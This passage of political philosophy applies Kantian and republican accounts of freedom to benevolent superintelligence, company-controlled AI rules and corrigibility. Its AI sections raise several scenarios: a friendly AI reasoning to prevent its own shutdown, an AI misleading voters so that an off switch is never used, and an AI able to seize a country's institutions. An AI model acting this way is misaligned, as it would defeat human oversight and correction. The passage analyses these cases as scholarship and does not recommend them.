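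Widmer (2025), in *Kant's republican account of citizenship*, also finds a republican purpose in the distinction, without denying that Kant was prejudiced about sex and class. She argues that he cared about citizens' character and their ability to contest domination because he wanted non-arbitrary laws. In her view, this brings him closer to today's republicans. Pettit cites her book *Kant's Republic* (2026) as a recent account of Kantian republicanism.

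If Widmer is right, Kant chose a bad way to achieve a good aim. His rule keeps the landowner from using his servants' votes, but it lets him help make the laws about domestic service while they have no say. A secret ballot and a ban on dismissing people for how they vote would deal with the corruption without taking away anyone's vote. The exclusion of women is even harder to defend, because the law did much to make them dependent. As a rule about voting, the distinction between active and passive citizens therefore misapplies Kant's own argument for a united will. Pettit does not treat this as a special fault of Kant's, since older republicans also often thought of people outside the propertied male mainstream as less than fully autonomous.

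Kant denied servants the vote because their employers had power over them, yet he still said that their freedom was intact. He must therefore have thought that formal independence is compatible with a good deal of material dependence. Giving a servant the vote would not end that dependence, because her employer could still put her out of her job and her home on the same day.

Mikalsen tries to explain Kant's remark by distinguishing what makes a state legitimate from what it ought to become. A state can have the right to rule if it protects servants from slave-like dependence, and still have a duty to reduce inequality so that all citizens can share in making the law. This plausibly makes Kant consistent, but it bases the case for reducing inequality on the political influence of the rich, not on the employer's power over the servant. In a country where money bought no influence, the servant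 could no longer use this argument to object to her position, although her employer would have as much power over her as before.

Other Kantians offer her more. Mikalsen notes that Ripstein and Helga Varden support labour laws to prevent exploitation. Rafeeq Hasan goes further, arguing that institutions violate innate equality if they let some people bind others without being equally bound in return. Vrousalis (2026) argues in *Kant on Citizenship and Poverty* that Kant's ideal of citizenship points to a republic of economically independent producers, who rely on one another's work but not on one another's private decisions. Such a society would have few servants to exclude from active citizenship. These proposals reduce the dependence that Kant tolerated, but they rely on a more demanding idea of independence than the one in his remark about passive citizens.

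### Whether unused power can violate a constraint

A combined theory has to reconcile a Kantian constraint, which limits what people do, with the republican complaint about power that nobody has used. The retired wrestler does nothing to Tom by being strong. She could obey a duty not to be able to overpower him only by making herself weak. To count unused power as a wrong, we have to say what somebody did or failed to do.

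Mikalsen's treatment of poverty suggests that the people who set up or maintain an arrangement can act wrongly by leaving someone at another's mercy. The wrestler does not wrong Tom by being strong, but the state wrongs him if it could police the lane and doesn't. The wrestler would also wrong him if she refused to live under a common authority. In either case, Tom has a complaint even if no one has touched him.

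The guarantee problem limits this answer. A state can't have a duty to ensure that nobody can ever break into a house, so it can owe people only adequate protection. Suppose it has one patrol car for two dangerous lanes, one with two residents and the other with thirty. It must leave some people exposed, and it seems reasonable to send the car where it will protect more of them. But this treats protection as a goal, which a pure constraint was supposed to rule out. Pettit (2017) holds in *Political realism meets civic republicanism* that a realistic political theory should not prescribe a collective constraint of this kind.

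A theory can still use both ideas if it applies Kant's to authority and Pettit's to the ability to interfere. The state may never give one person uncontrolled authority over another, whatever the benefit. Within that limit, it should reduce people's uncontrolled ability to interfere with one another as far as it can. For example, the village council may not give someone such authority over Mary, but it may send the patrol to the busier lane. This theory is consistent, but it does not give a single account of what is wrong with both uncontrolled authority and the uncontrolled ability to interfere.

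Cass (2023) argues in *What Is the Point of Nondomination?* that the point of protecting people from domination is to give them equal civic status rather than freedom. This suggests another way to combine the two theories. A Kantian could say that the wrestler's unchecked strength leaves Tom free but not equal. The slave would be neither free nor equal, since the law gives the master authority over him. Kantians could accept this without changing their idea of freedom, but republicans would have to give up the claim that Tom is unfree.

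The case of two people alone on an island is harder for any of these combined theories. The stronger claims no authority and would accept a common judge, but there is nobody else to be one, and no state has neglected the weaker. Gregory (2023), in *Does the Kantian State Dominate?*, describes Kant's state of nature as a condition in which private wills dominate one another, because each uses force according to its own judgement. But the stronger islander uses no force, and if the problem is just the lack of a judge, it affects both islanders alike. Pettit can say that only the weaker is dominated. He can also call this bad without saying that anyone has done wrong, because he does not have to treat every complaint about freedom as a claim that someone has breached a constraint.

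## The republican argument that a friendly superintelligence would still be a master

A superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human being, could stand to everyone on Earth as the stronger islander stands to the weaker, with nobody else able to restrain it. Many researchers who fear such an AI hope to make it friendly, so that it would want people to do well. In 2023, the philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's account of freedom to argue that people would be unfree even under a friendly superintelligence. He started from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that intelligent machines might keep people as pets if people were lucky. Some people like this idea, and *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, as saying that people want to be the family pet. Sparrow answers that people would still be pets even if their owner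 were kind.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if no other agent has the power to interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence would have this power, because it could defeat any attempt to restrain it.
3. Friendliness would affect what the superintelligence wanted to do, but not what it was able to do.
4. So people living with a friendly superintelligence would be unfree, however well it treated them.
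5. People have strong reason to want to be free.
6. So they have strong reason not to create a superintelligence, even a friendly one.

The third premise extends to AI the republican argument about the slave with a kind master. A dog may roam the house and sleep on the bed, but only as long as its owner allows it.

Sparrow takes the second premise, without trying to prove it, from the researchers he is criticising, who want to make a superintelligence friendly because they think nobody could stop an unfriendly one. His argument is therefore most effective against them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also finds it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity if it wanted to. Someone who thinks engineers could always switch the AI off can reject the premise. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports a common argument that more power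 and a better chance of survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal. If that is right, even a friendly AI would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't help anyone afterwards.

### Consultation, fixed motives and the eyeball test

Sparrow argues that a government must do more than listen if its citizens are to be free. Its power must be "hostage to reason", so that unconvinced citizens can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. Even if a friendly one always asked them what they wanted and interfered only to carry out their decisions, as a civil servant does for a parliament, it would be doing them a favour.

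No single citizen can overthrow a government either, and Pettit relies on courts, elections and protest much more than on revolution. But these checks would fail against a superintelligence for the same reason. When Rosa's tribunal rules against the government, she depends on many people to enforce the ruling, and if some refuse, others can replace them. A tribunal that ruled against a superintelligence would depend on the superintelligence to comply.

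Sparrow also considers an AI that will never want to harm people. He thinks it would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it did want to. People would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that an AI with fixed motives might be stuck with a mistaken idea of people's interests. He also wonders whether a system with such limits would be an agent at all.

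Luck answers this last doubt by pointing out that most people cannot form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are agents. Pettit's definition supports Luck, since it counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. An AI with one unchangeable goal could still meet this definition by adapting how it pursues that goal.

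A more serious problem is that Sparrow's condition protects everyone only if the AI cannot act against anybody's interests, and people's interests conflict. If a company built a superintelligence that could never act against its directors' interests, the directors would escape domination by the AI but would themselves dominate everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that a fully aligned AI would pursue the goals of the humans it served, even thoughtless or malicious ones, and that probably no human can be trusted with so much power.

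Sparrow also appeals to the eyeball test, arguing that people could not meet a superintelligence as equals and would have reason to pander to it, as pets do to the people who feed them. But the test concerns inequality of power, not intelligence. Most people can look a brilliant physicist in the eye, because the physicist has no power to interfere in their lives. The test therefore adds little to Sparrow's second premise.

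Pettit's test of adequate protection may even count against him. If a superintelligence were certain to stay friendly and flattery never influenced it, nobody would have good reason to fear or flatter it. People would then seem to pass the test, yet the AI could still interfere at will, so by Pettit's definition it would dominate them. Pettit could insist that people's security must come from law or some other outside check, not from the character of whoever has power over them. But then people would fail the test because nothing checked the AI, whether or not they had any reason to fear it.

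### Which definition Sparrow needs

Sparrow quotes Pettit's 1997 definition of domination, which depends on whether anything forces the powerful to track people's interests. Some friendly AIs might not dominate anyone by that definition. For example, a superintelligence might run a country's economy under a separate monitoring system that regularly asks people what they want and shuts the superintelligence down if it stops serving the interests they report. The people cannot instruct, appeal to or replace either system. Like the gambler's sister, this superintelligence would not dominate anyone by the 1997 definition but would by the 2012 one, because the people subject to its power do not control it.

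A defender of Sparrow could say that the monitor is part of the AI, so it no more checks the AI than a master's conscience checks the master. This is a good answer if the same designers built both systems to work as one, but it is less convincing if the monitor is independent and strong enough to overpower the AI.

*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to algorithms already in use and the companies behind them, quotes an even earlier definition, from Pettit in 1996: a dominating agent can interfere "with impunity and at will" in some of another's choices. This definition does not mention interests, and it fits a superintelligence that nobody can punish or stop. But the AI with a strong monitor would not act with impunity, so this definition might not count it as dominating either.

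Sparrow therefore needs the later control wording to cover every friendly superintelligence. He is already close to it, because he also takes from *Republicanism* the idea that people must be able to contest decisions effectively, and Luck uses the later wording when reconstructing Sparrow's argument. But this wording commits Sparrow to the more demanding claim that people are unfree even when something outside an AI reliably makes it serve the interests they recognise, simply because they do not control the AI themselves.

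### An AI certain never to interfere

Carter and Kramer's view that freedom depends on the probability of interference may seem stronger for AI than for human masters. Grief, age or drink can change a kind master, so we can rarely be certain he will stay kind. But an engineer might one day be able to guarantee an AI's motives for as long as it exists.

Pettit replies that people can object to an existing master's power, however unlikely he is to use it. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that could interfere if it wished dominates people now, even if there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that it will ever wish to.

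The reply is less helpful if the AI cannot form the wish. Pettit explains another's power over you by what they would do if their will turned against you. If an AI's will cannot turn against people, that situation can never arise. We might conclude that the AI has great strength but no power to use it against people, just as a train is strong enough to demolish a house but cannot reach one away from its rails. Or we might say that it has the power as long as nothing outside it would prevent it from acting. Sparrow takes the first view when he says that people would be free if an AI could not act against their interests. He therefore needs a clear distinction between being unable to want something and being extremely unlikely to want it. Pettit's account doesn't provide one, as the case of the employer who hates dismissing people showed.

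Even on Carter and Kramer's probability view, people would not be entirely free under the kind of AI that Luck defends, because it would sometimes interfere. If it overruled one human decision in every million, they would lose a little freedom on this view, while on Pettit's view they would also be making the other 999,999 decisions by its permission.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in the place of the superintelligence. Slightly shortened, the new argument is:

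1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. God would have an uncontrolled power to interfere in people's choices, and so would dominate them.
4. So people should not want God to exist.

Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of God as a being who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and whose perfect goodness follows from these qualities. The argument does not assume that God exists or ever intervenes in the world. Sparrow's answers also apply to this God. God's goodness gives people no control over God, and they can neither overthrow God nor meet God as equals. So anyone who would like a good God to exist, whether or not they believe in one, has to reject one of the premises.

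A republican can accept the conclusion, since it is not obviously confused to dislike the thought of a being who could overrule any decision one made. Another of Luck's examples is more awkward for republicans. A distant civilisation might be advanced enough to interfere on Earth, but too good to do so unless interfering was right. By Pettit's definition, it already dominates people on Earth if it knows about them and what it could do to them, yet it seems strange to wish that no such civilisation existed. Gädeke's narrower account of domination does not settle the question, because she set aside beings strong enough to need nobody's support.

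But people can be glad that something exists and still deny that anyone may create it. Villagers might be glad that a wise and powerful stranger lives nearby, yet object if three of their neighbours planned to make such a person their ruler. Sparrow is asking whether to build a superintelligence, and Luck's comparison with God does not address the objection that whoever built one would put everyone else under its power.

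Luck also finds a hint of support in *Republicanism*, where Pettit worried that his recommendations might be an unattainable wish-list, and that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the republic he described. Luck suggests that Pettit's intuition may therefore run against Sparrow's, though he allows that the phrase may be merely rhetorical. Even taken literally, the phrase does not favour a benevolent master. Incorruptible machines might make excellent officials in Pettit's republic, but citizens would still have to be able to contest their decisions and remove them, so a machine that nobody could remove would not sustain that republic.

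### Luck's two futures

Luck himself rejects the premise that people should want to be free, at least if that means wholly free. He describes two possible futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people develop technologies that make them decadent. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has, or nearly has, a superintelligence. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better, although it dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want only "optimal freedom", as much freedom as they can have under a dominator that interferes only when it is right to.

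Luck seems right about which future is better, but his example does not show that humanity needs a master. In the worse future, people have unchecked power over the aliens, which republicans would oppose as firmly as Luck does. They would want humans and aliens to control a check on humanity together. Luck's example shows that an AI answerable to nobody is better than no check at all, but he does not compare it with a shared check. His example from ordinary life omits the same comparison. He thinks it would be right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child slightly too harshly. Courts and social workers already draw roughly this line, under laws that citizens can change.

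Luck also stipulates that his AI knows when interference is right. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call his approach highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. One reason to agree is that people who did not understand the AI could not tell whether it had overruled them for a good reason. Nor could they tell whether it was Luck's guardian or a convincing imitation. Luck does not claim to know which they would get, and says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

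Forethought, a research organisation, has published an essay on whether the best future is one in which AIs, rather than people, make most high-stakes decisions. The worries it discusses include that this could help someone seize power, that it could fix the future permanently, and that a hybrid system might be better. A hybrid in which people could overrule the AI might escape Sparrow's objection.

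Sparrow could accept part of Luck's case. He claims only that freedom gives people a strong reason not to create a superintelligence, and he allows that becoming an AI's pets might be justified in some circumstances. Pettit also accepts that a government may have to tolerate some domination. But Luck goes further than saying that freedom can be outweighed. He says that if a friendly superintelligence would be bad, the reason would not be that people had less freedom, provided the right kind of agent had reduced it. His examples don't support this, because a loss of freedom is still a loss even when it is worth accepting.

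### From children to adults

Luck also draws support for optimal freedom from Gheaus's *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2021). Gheaus uses a version of Pettit's earlier, interest-tracking definition because she thinks the control wording does not fit children, who lack the authority to control how adults bring them up. Even by the earlier definition, parents dominate their children. A father who likes football may take his daughter to a match when swimming would do her more good, and nobody will hold him to account. Officials could prevent this only by watching the family constantly, which would destroy the intimacy that children need. Gheaus concludes that removing all such power would be worse for children than leaving parents with some of it.

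Luck infers that domination is sometimes permissible. He accepts that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and says he is not arguing that adults are too immature to govern themselves. But the example of children then shows only that it is permissible to dominate some people, for reasons that apply to them. Gheaus's reasons mostly don't apply to adults. Children cannot yet make many decisions for themselves, and she thinks adults' power over them should shrink as they grow up. Luck does not suggest that people would ever outgrow a superintelligence. Gheaus also says that children need care from "attentive and affectionate human beings, rather than robots". An AI could govern billions of adults without being close to any of them.

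Gheaus suggests how her argument might extend to adults. They depend on partners and friends who can hurt them with impunity, and they could not remove this power without losing love and intimacy. She thinks adults may accept such domination partly because they are free to leave, even if leaving is hard. That reason would not apply to a superintelligence that could interfere anywhere on Earth, because nobody could leave it.

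Luck says people should object only if they are wrongly dominated, but Gheaus thinks that even justified domination is regrettable and that republicans should reduce it as far as they can. She does not trust parents' good character to do this, because the evidence on abuse and neglect shows how often it fails. She would instead end parents' monopoly of care by giving every child lasting relationships with several adults. These adults could not exclude one another except for the child's sake, so a child could turn to one if another failed them. If her argument applied to AI at all, it would favour dividing power among several systems over trusting a single benevolent one.

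### Contesting a more capable agent

Even divided power might not help people who could not judge what the systems were doing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government, including Pettit's, assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To test this, Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking whether states comply with treaties. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it periodically. The AI at least tries to do its job. Rost judges this arrangement by six standards and finds that any version of it would fail four of them, including non-domination.

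Rost compares the AI with existing unelected expert bodies. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate. National governments, the European Parliament and the courts can restrain the European Commission, though some critics think these checks are too weak. When such a body dominates people, republicans can propose to reform it. Rost argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from the gap in ability. A legal right to override the AI is useless to people who cannot override it in practice. Other safeguards fail along with contestation, because people cannot hold the AI to account or accept its reasons unless they can judge what it is doing. Rost concludes that better institutions will not solve the problem, and that republicans need new theory about what control would mean in such a case.

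This conclusion is too strong if it means that people can control only agents whose abilities match their own. People need not understand an agent to refuse or stop it. A client who cannot follow her lawyer's reasoning can still dismiss him, and in Gheaus's scheme, a child can turn from one adult to another without being as capable as either.

People might be unable to stop a superintelligence, however, because they did not understand it. Rost notes that it could shape the measures people used to judge its record. Suppose they voted every year on whether to keep it running. It might mislead them about the alternatives without anyone noticing, and misrepresenting an option is interference in Pettit's sense. People could then have an off switch they were physically able to use, while the AI in effect decided whether they used it.

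Rost also considers the objection that the result is built in, since standards taken from democratic and republican theory are bound to condemn a ruler whom people cannot understand. Rost replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely satisfy the accountability standard, while emergency powers strain the standard that people must be able to correct those in charge. This shows that the standards can distinguish good arrangements from bad ones, but it does not fully answer the objection. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep existing checks working, so contestation fails partly by definition. How large a gap people could manage in practice, with good tools and advisers, remains an open question.

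Rost allows that several superintelligences with different objectives might check one another, and suggests that any workable proposal would need something like this. Like Gheaus's remedy for children, this would help people by giving them somewhere else to turn, but it would not be enough to make them free by Pettit's later definition. If the superintelligences answered only to one another, people would be like the subjects of rival kings, who are safer because they can flee from one to another but control none of them.

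## Where the two accounts disagree about benevolent AI control

An AI might have power over people because it is a superintelligence that nobody can restrain, but its power might also depend on a company that runs it or a law that gives it a public task. The six arrangements below differ in where the AI's power comes from, but in all of them it treats people well. Few authors have judged such cases directly. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) defends the sixth on republican grounds, and *Digital Domination* applies Pettit's early definition to companies like the one in the first. Kantians have said less, so the Kantian verdicts here mostly follow from what Ripstein and Love say about human beings. As before, "inferred" marks a verdict that follows from the definitions.

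| Arrangement | Kantian independence | Republican non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| A company can rewrite its AI's rules at will | Wrong once the rules bind people who have not accepted them (inferred) | Domination (stated by *Digital Domination* for advertising and social media) |
| An AI could seize control but obeys the law | It wrongs nobody, but people lack assurance (inferred from Love's general claim) | Domination (stated by Sparrow for any friendly superintelligence) |
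| An AI uses devices or data without harm | Wrong for devices, unsettled for data (inferred) | Slight interference; the power to enter matters more (inferred) |
| People depend on help that can stop | No wrong by the provider (inferred) | Depends on the starting point (inferred) |
| An AI regime ends domination among people | Nobody may set it up, whatever the results (inferred) | Everyone has a master (stated by Rost); it may still be an improvement (inferred) |
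| Automated rules replace officials' discretion | Acceptable under public law, with little gain in freedom (inferred) | Less domination, under conditions (stated by Sparks and Jayaram) |

### A company that can rewrite its AI's rules

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its AI models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, supporting human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them. Developers direct their own applications within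 those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

Much of OpenAI's Model Spec should please a defender of freedom. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may tell a user that they could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about their second thoughts as their decision. This is more respect than Kant's fatherly ruler showed his subjects.

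But OpenAI alone decides what the Spec says. As Mowshowitz notes, the Spec is the only source of the highest-ranking instructions, which users and developers cannot override. In October, OpenAI moved a rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions from that level to one that users can override. The change may make no practical difference, but people affected by the side effects of someone else's instructions had no say in it. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new Spec, but it is free to ignore the answers.

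For a republican, that is nearly enough to show domination, because a company is an agent, OpenAI knows that it can change the rules, and the people who use its models cannot stop it. *Digital Domination* argues that the companies behind advertising and social media algorithms have dominating power, whether or not they ever misuse it. A republican must also identify which choices OpenAI can interfere in. Withdrawing a feature may only be withdrawing a favour, but misrepresenting someone's options is interference in Pettit's sense. For example, OpenAI could quietly change the rules to favour a partner bank, so that the model misleads a woman who asks which of three mortgages is cheapest. The Spec's commitment to honesty rules this out, but OpenAI could revise that commitment too. Consumer law and rival companies make such a change costly, so the domination is a matter of degree. OpenAI's *Inside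 our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favours AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", but by Pettit's standard, people who help to shape the rules also need some way to make their objections count.

The Kantian objection arises only when rules bind people who have not accepted them. A firm that sells a service on its own terms decides only what to do with its own means, as Sam does with his shop, and customers who dislike the terms can refuse them. But if a town lets OpenAI's model decide who gets a council flat, under whatever version of the Spec is in force that day, each applicant is subject to a rule that a private company has made for the whole town. No applicant can make rules for the company in return. Even an excellent rule would have the wrong source, because on Kant's argument only the united will may make law for everyone. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*,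 Lazar (2024) holds that people can properly govern through algorithms only if they aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so. OpenAI might aim at justified ends in this town and still lack the authority to govern it.

Both accounts condemn the arrangement, but they would accept different remedies. If an elected parliament enacted the Spec word for word and kept the right to amend it, the Kantian would have little to object to, even if the same people got the flats. Pettit would also ask whether applicants could appeal and whether voters could get the law changed. If competition made it ruinous for OpenAI to treat anyone badly, Pettit could count that as some protection, but the Kantian would still object that a private company was making the law, however well it behaved.

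### An AI that could take control and doesn't

The next case is an AI that could take over a country's banks, power stations and army at any time, but holds no office, claims no authority and obeys every law. On Sparrow's view, it still dominates everyone, because people keep their institutions only as long as it lets them. Love claims that uncontrolled power need not violate anyone's right to freedom. This suggests that the AI does not violate that right, because, like the retired wrestler, it claims no right to use its power.

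The comparison with the wrestler is imperfect, because a state can send police to her lane and nobody could send police to this AI. This should trouble a Kantian, because in the *Doctrine of Right* people leave the state of nature when law determines what belongs to each of them and an adequate external power, not their own, secures it. No external power secures anything against the AI, so people and the AI seem to remain in a state of nature with each other, however well it behaves. A Kantian can then object to the arrangement without calling the AI a master, by blaming the people who built it, or the state that let them, for taking away an assurance that citizens used to have. A Kantian who cares only about authority would reply that the law remains in force as long as everyone, including the AI, is answerable to it.

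Wright applies Kant's political philosophy to the design of machines. Because nobody may settle disputed rights for everyone else, Wright concludes that an autonomous machine should follow the judgments of a legitimate public authority rather than anyone's private ethics, unless a law clearly violates freedom and equality, for example by establishing a caste system. Wright contrasts this machine with one that obeys only to avoid legal liability, which would probably ignore a legitimate law that nobody was likely to enforce.

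An AI that nobody can punish will obey the law only if it respects the law, as Wright recommends. Laws can usually work whatever people's motives for obeying, since fear of prison can stop a would-be burglar who has no respect for the law. With such an AI, however, respect for law is the only thing that prevents a takeover. Wright's advice to designers is sound, but a republican will say that everyone's dependence on that respect is itself the problem.

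The same goes for an AI that lets people correct it and shut it down, a property researchers call corrigibility. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec requires it of OpenAI's models. Rost finds the idea paradoxical in a superintelligence, which would have to accept constraints it could overcome. It might accept them because it valued doing so, perhaps after reasoning its way there, or because its design made escape impossible. A system too weak to escape would not be the superintelligence Rost has in mind. By Pettit's definition, an AI still has people in its power if it accepts correction only because it values doing so, but it may not if it cannot escape.

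In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This remedy is republican, whatever their philosophy, because it reduces what an AI can do instead of relying on its goals. On the Kantian account, only the argument about assurance gives people a reason based on freedom to ask for such limits. Someone who thinks only authority matters could support them as a safety measure but not as a protection of liberty.

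### Borrowed laptops and borrowed data

In a hypothetical case, an AI uses a million people's laptops every night while they sleep to look for a malaria vaccine. It opens no files, does not wear out the batteries and pays for the electricity, and no owner ever notices. Ripstein's verdict on the nap seems to apply here too. Whoever runs the AI has used the owners' property for a purpose they did not choose, and the value of a vaccine does not substitute for their consent.

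On Pettit's account, this involves very little interference but a good deal of power. An AI that can run a program on anyone's laptop can probably also read the owner's letters or lock the owner out. As with the nap, repairing the flaw the next day would largely end the republican worry but would not weaken the Kantian complaint. But unlike the napping stranger, who could get into only one bedroom, an AI might get into every home in the country at once.

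Kantians have a harder time explaining what is wrong with collecting data about someone. A neighbour who notices that a woman leaves for work at seven has learned something about her without using anything that belongs to her. If an AI learns the same thing by switching on the location sensor in her phone, the wrong may lie in using the phone rather than in having the information. If the AI learns it from a camera on a public street, she needs a law about information before she can say that anyone has used what is hers. Valentini's charge of circularity therefore applies here too. A republican can begin by asking what someone who knows when the woman is out could do to her.

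*Digital Domination* gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. The paper holds that he is already unfree, though nobody has obstructed him, because he changes his behaviour to suit an algorithm he can't control. This is doubtful by the paper's own definition. The paper quotes Pettit's early view that interference is "a more or less intentional attempt" to worsen someone's choices, and illustrates what this excludes with a passenger who unknowingly takes another's favourite seat on the Metro. The advertiser knows nothing about the proposal, so spoiling it would also be an accident.

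A better example in the paper is research that Facebook helped carry out. The researchers made people's news feeds more positive or more negative, and found that people's own posts shifted in the same direction. A company that can do this deliberately has the kind of power Pettit describes, even in years when it runs no experiments. The Kantian question of whether the users had agreed to serve the researchers' purpose arises only because there was an experiment.

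### Help that can be withdrawn

Omar is blind, and an AI reads his post, guides him across roads and helps him do his job. The company that runs it can close his account whenever it likes. His position is like that of Ada, whose neighbour pays for her medicine, and the same verdicts can be inferred. On the Kantian account, the company does Omar no wrong. Pettit's verdict depends on whether the starting point is the help Omar has been getting or the help the company owes him.

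*Digital Domination* gives two reasons why leaving a provider, as Omar might, may not protect people. To escape Google's data collection, for example, they would have to give up so many ordinary tools, including email and online documents, that they might not be able to keep a job. They would also still live under politicians and laws that other people chose while using the platforms they had left. Both points are fair, but they show only how much people depend on these companies. To show that a company interferes when it stops helping, a republican still needs to settle the starting point.

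The paper also reports a case in which a company did withdraw its help. Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access to end the bid. *Digital Domination* allows that this may have been reasonable, but objects that OpenAI's decision took a potential candidate off the ballot. This overstates OpenAI's power if Miller could have used another company's model. A Kantian would ordinarily say that OpenAI refused to lend its means to someone else's project, as anyone may. But if no campaign could run without OpenAI's models, its refusals would determine who could stand for office. Since that is a matter for public law, the Kantian would then share the republican's objection.

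Both accounts can recommend a law that entitles Omar to the help he needs, or to enough money to buy it elsewhere. The Kantian reason, from Mikalsen's argument about poverty, is that a state that enforces the company's ownership should not leave Omar's livelihood to the company's goodwill. The law works because a court can compel a company to obey it. If the help came from a superintelligence that no court could compel, the law could declare that Omar had a right to it but could not enforce that right.

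### A regime that frees people from one another

Suppose an AI that nobody can remove governs a country and uses its power only to stop people from gaining power over each other. It has ended forced labour and forced marriage, and employers can no longer threaten their workers.

As Rost observes, a perfectly benevolent governor can still dominate people by Pettit's standard. But these citizens may not have been better off before, and because Pettit treats non-domination as a goal, he can compare their earlier situation with life under the AI. If eight million of the country's ten million people used to be free and two million lived under private masters, the regime has freed two million from their masters but put all ten million under a new one. Nobody now has the status of a free person, so the republican should consider this a bad exchange. If all ten million used to live under both private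 masters and a brutal dictator, nobody had that status to lose. The AI is then better by some of Pettit's measures, because it uses its power less and imposes lighter penalties, but worse by others, because its power is permanent and meets no obstacles. Pettit does not say how to add these up, but a republican could reasonably accept the AI as the lesser evil. Unlike Luck, the republican would still regard the citizens' subjection to it as a loss.

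A Kantian would not make the comparison. Nobody may place a whole people under a ruler in order to free some of them from others, just as the village may not give Mary to the landowner in order to free five labourers. The labourers may still be freed by force, because the landowner's hold on them was never rightful. An AI acting for the victims may therefore break open his labour camp, but it may not stay on and govern the people it has released.

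It may be hard to let an AI rescue people without letting it rule them. Rost describes three ways in which an AI with a limited public task could come to do much more. Legislatures might give it new tasks because it had done the old ones well, it might exceed its mandate in an emergency and get approval afterwards, or the limits of its task might be vague from the start. Rost contrasts this with the Roman office of dictator, which lasted at most six months. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. In Rost's view, the office worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. A superintelligence might face none of these constraints.

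### An AI with no human behind it

Lazar observes that people's relations with a company or a bot so far reduce to relations with the people who run the company or who design and deploy the bot. He adds that generative AI may one day change this. If an AI regime's builders are dead, or can no longer change what it does, it is unclear whose choices its subjects live under.

Pettit and Kant have different tests for who can be a master. Pettit's master must be an agent, and a capable AI can meet his definition whether or not it has an inner life. Kant's master must be a person with a power of choice, which such an AI might not be. If no human is directing the AI, its control is therefore still domination on the republican account, but on the Kantian account it violates independence only if the AI is such a person.

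If the AI has a power of choice, the people it governs are subject to another's choice, and it is a despot however kindly it rules. If it has no such power, they are not subject to anyone's choice. The AI may still shut roads and disarm militias, but it limits what people can do only as a flood would, and they remain independent of one another. This is surprising because life under the regime may be exactly the same in both cases.

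Kantians can also object to benevolent AI control even if the AI has no capacity for choice. Such an AI cannot make law in everyone's name, because it has no will with which to represent theirs. People could learn to work around its commands, as farmers work around the seasons, but the commands would not settle what people owed one another. If the AI also prevented people from setting up a common authority, it would keep them out of a rightful condition without being their master. And if its builders imposed it on everyone else, they did wrong, even if they are no longer there to answer for it.

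Republicans seem to have the more natural view of the regime itself, because a system that follows people's movements, predicts what they will try next and stops them is not much like a natural hazard such as a flood. Kantians could agree if they counted such a system as having a power of choice. The AI certainly uses means to pursue purposes, but we can't tell from Kant's political writings whether it sets those purposes or only carries out the ones its training gave it.

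### A machine in the monarch's place

Kant accepted rule by a republican-minded monarch as a stage on the way to a republic. An AI might seem well suited to that role because it would have no relatives to enrich and would not die and leave the throne to a bad heir, as Marcus Aurelius left his to Commodus.

Kant's acceptance does not justify creating such a ruler. The monarchs he had in mind already held power, and he thought that existing governments had a duty to move towards a republic. A people that already makes its laws through representatives would move away from a republic if it handed lawmaking to an AI. At most, the argument could apply to an AI regime that was already in place, or to a country where no public authority was left. Even there, the AI's intelligence would not give it a right to rule, since Kant denied that right to the Aeon.

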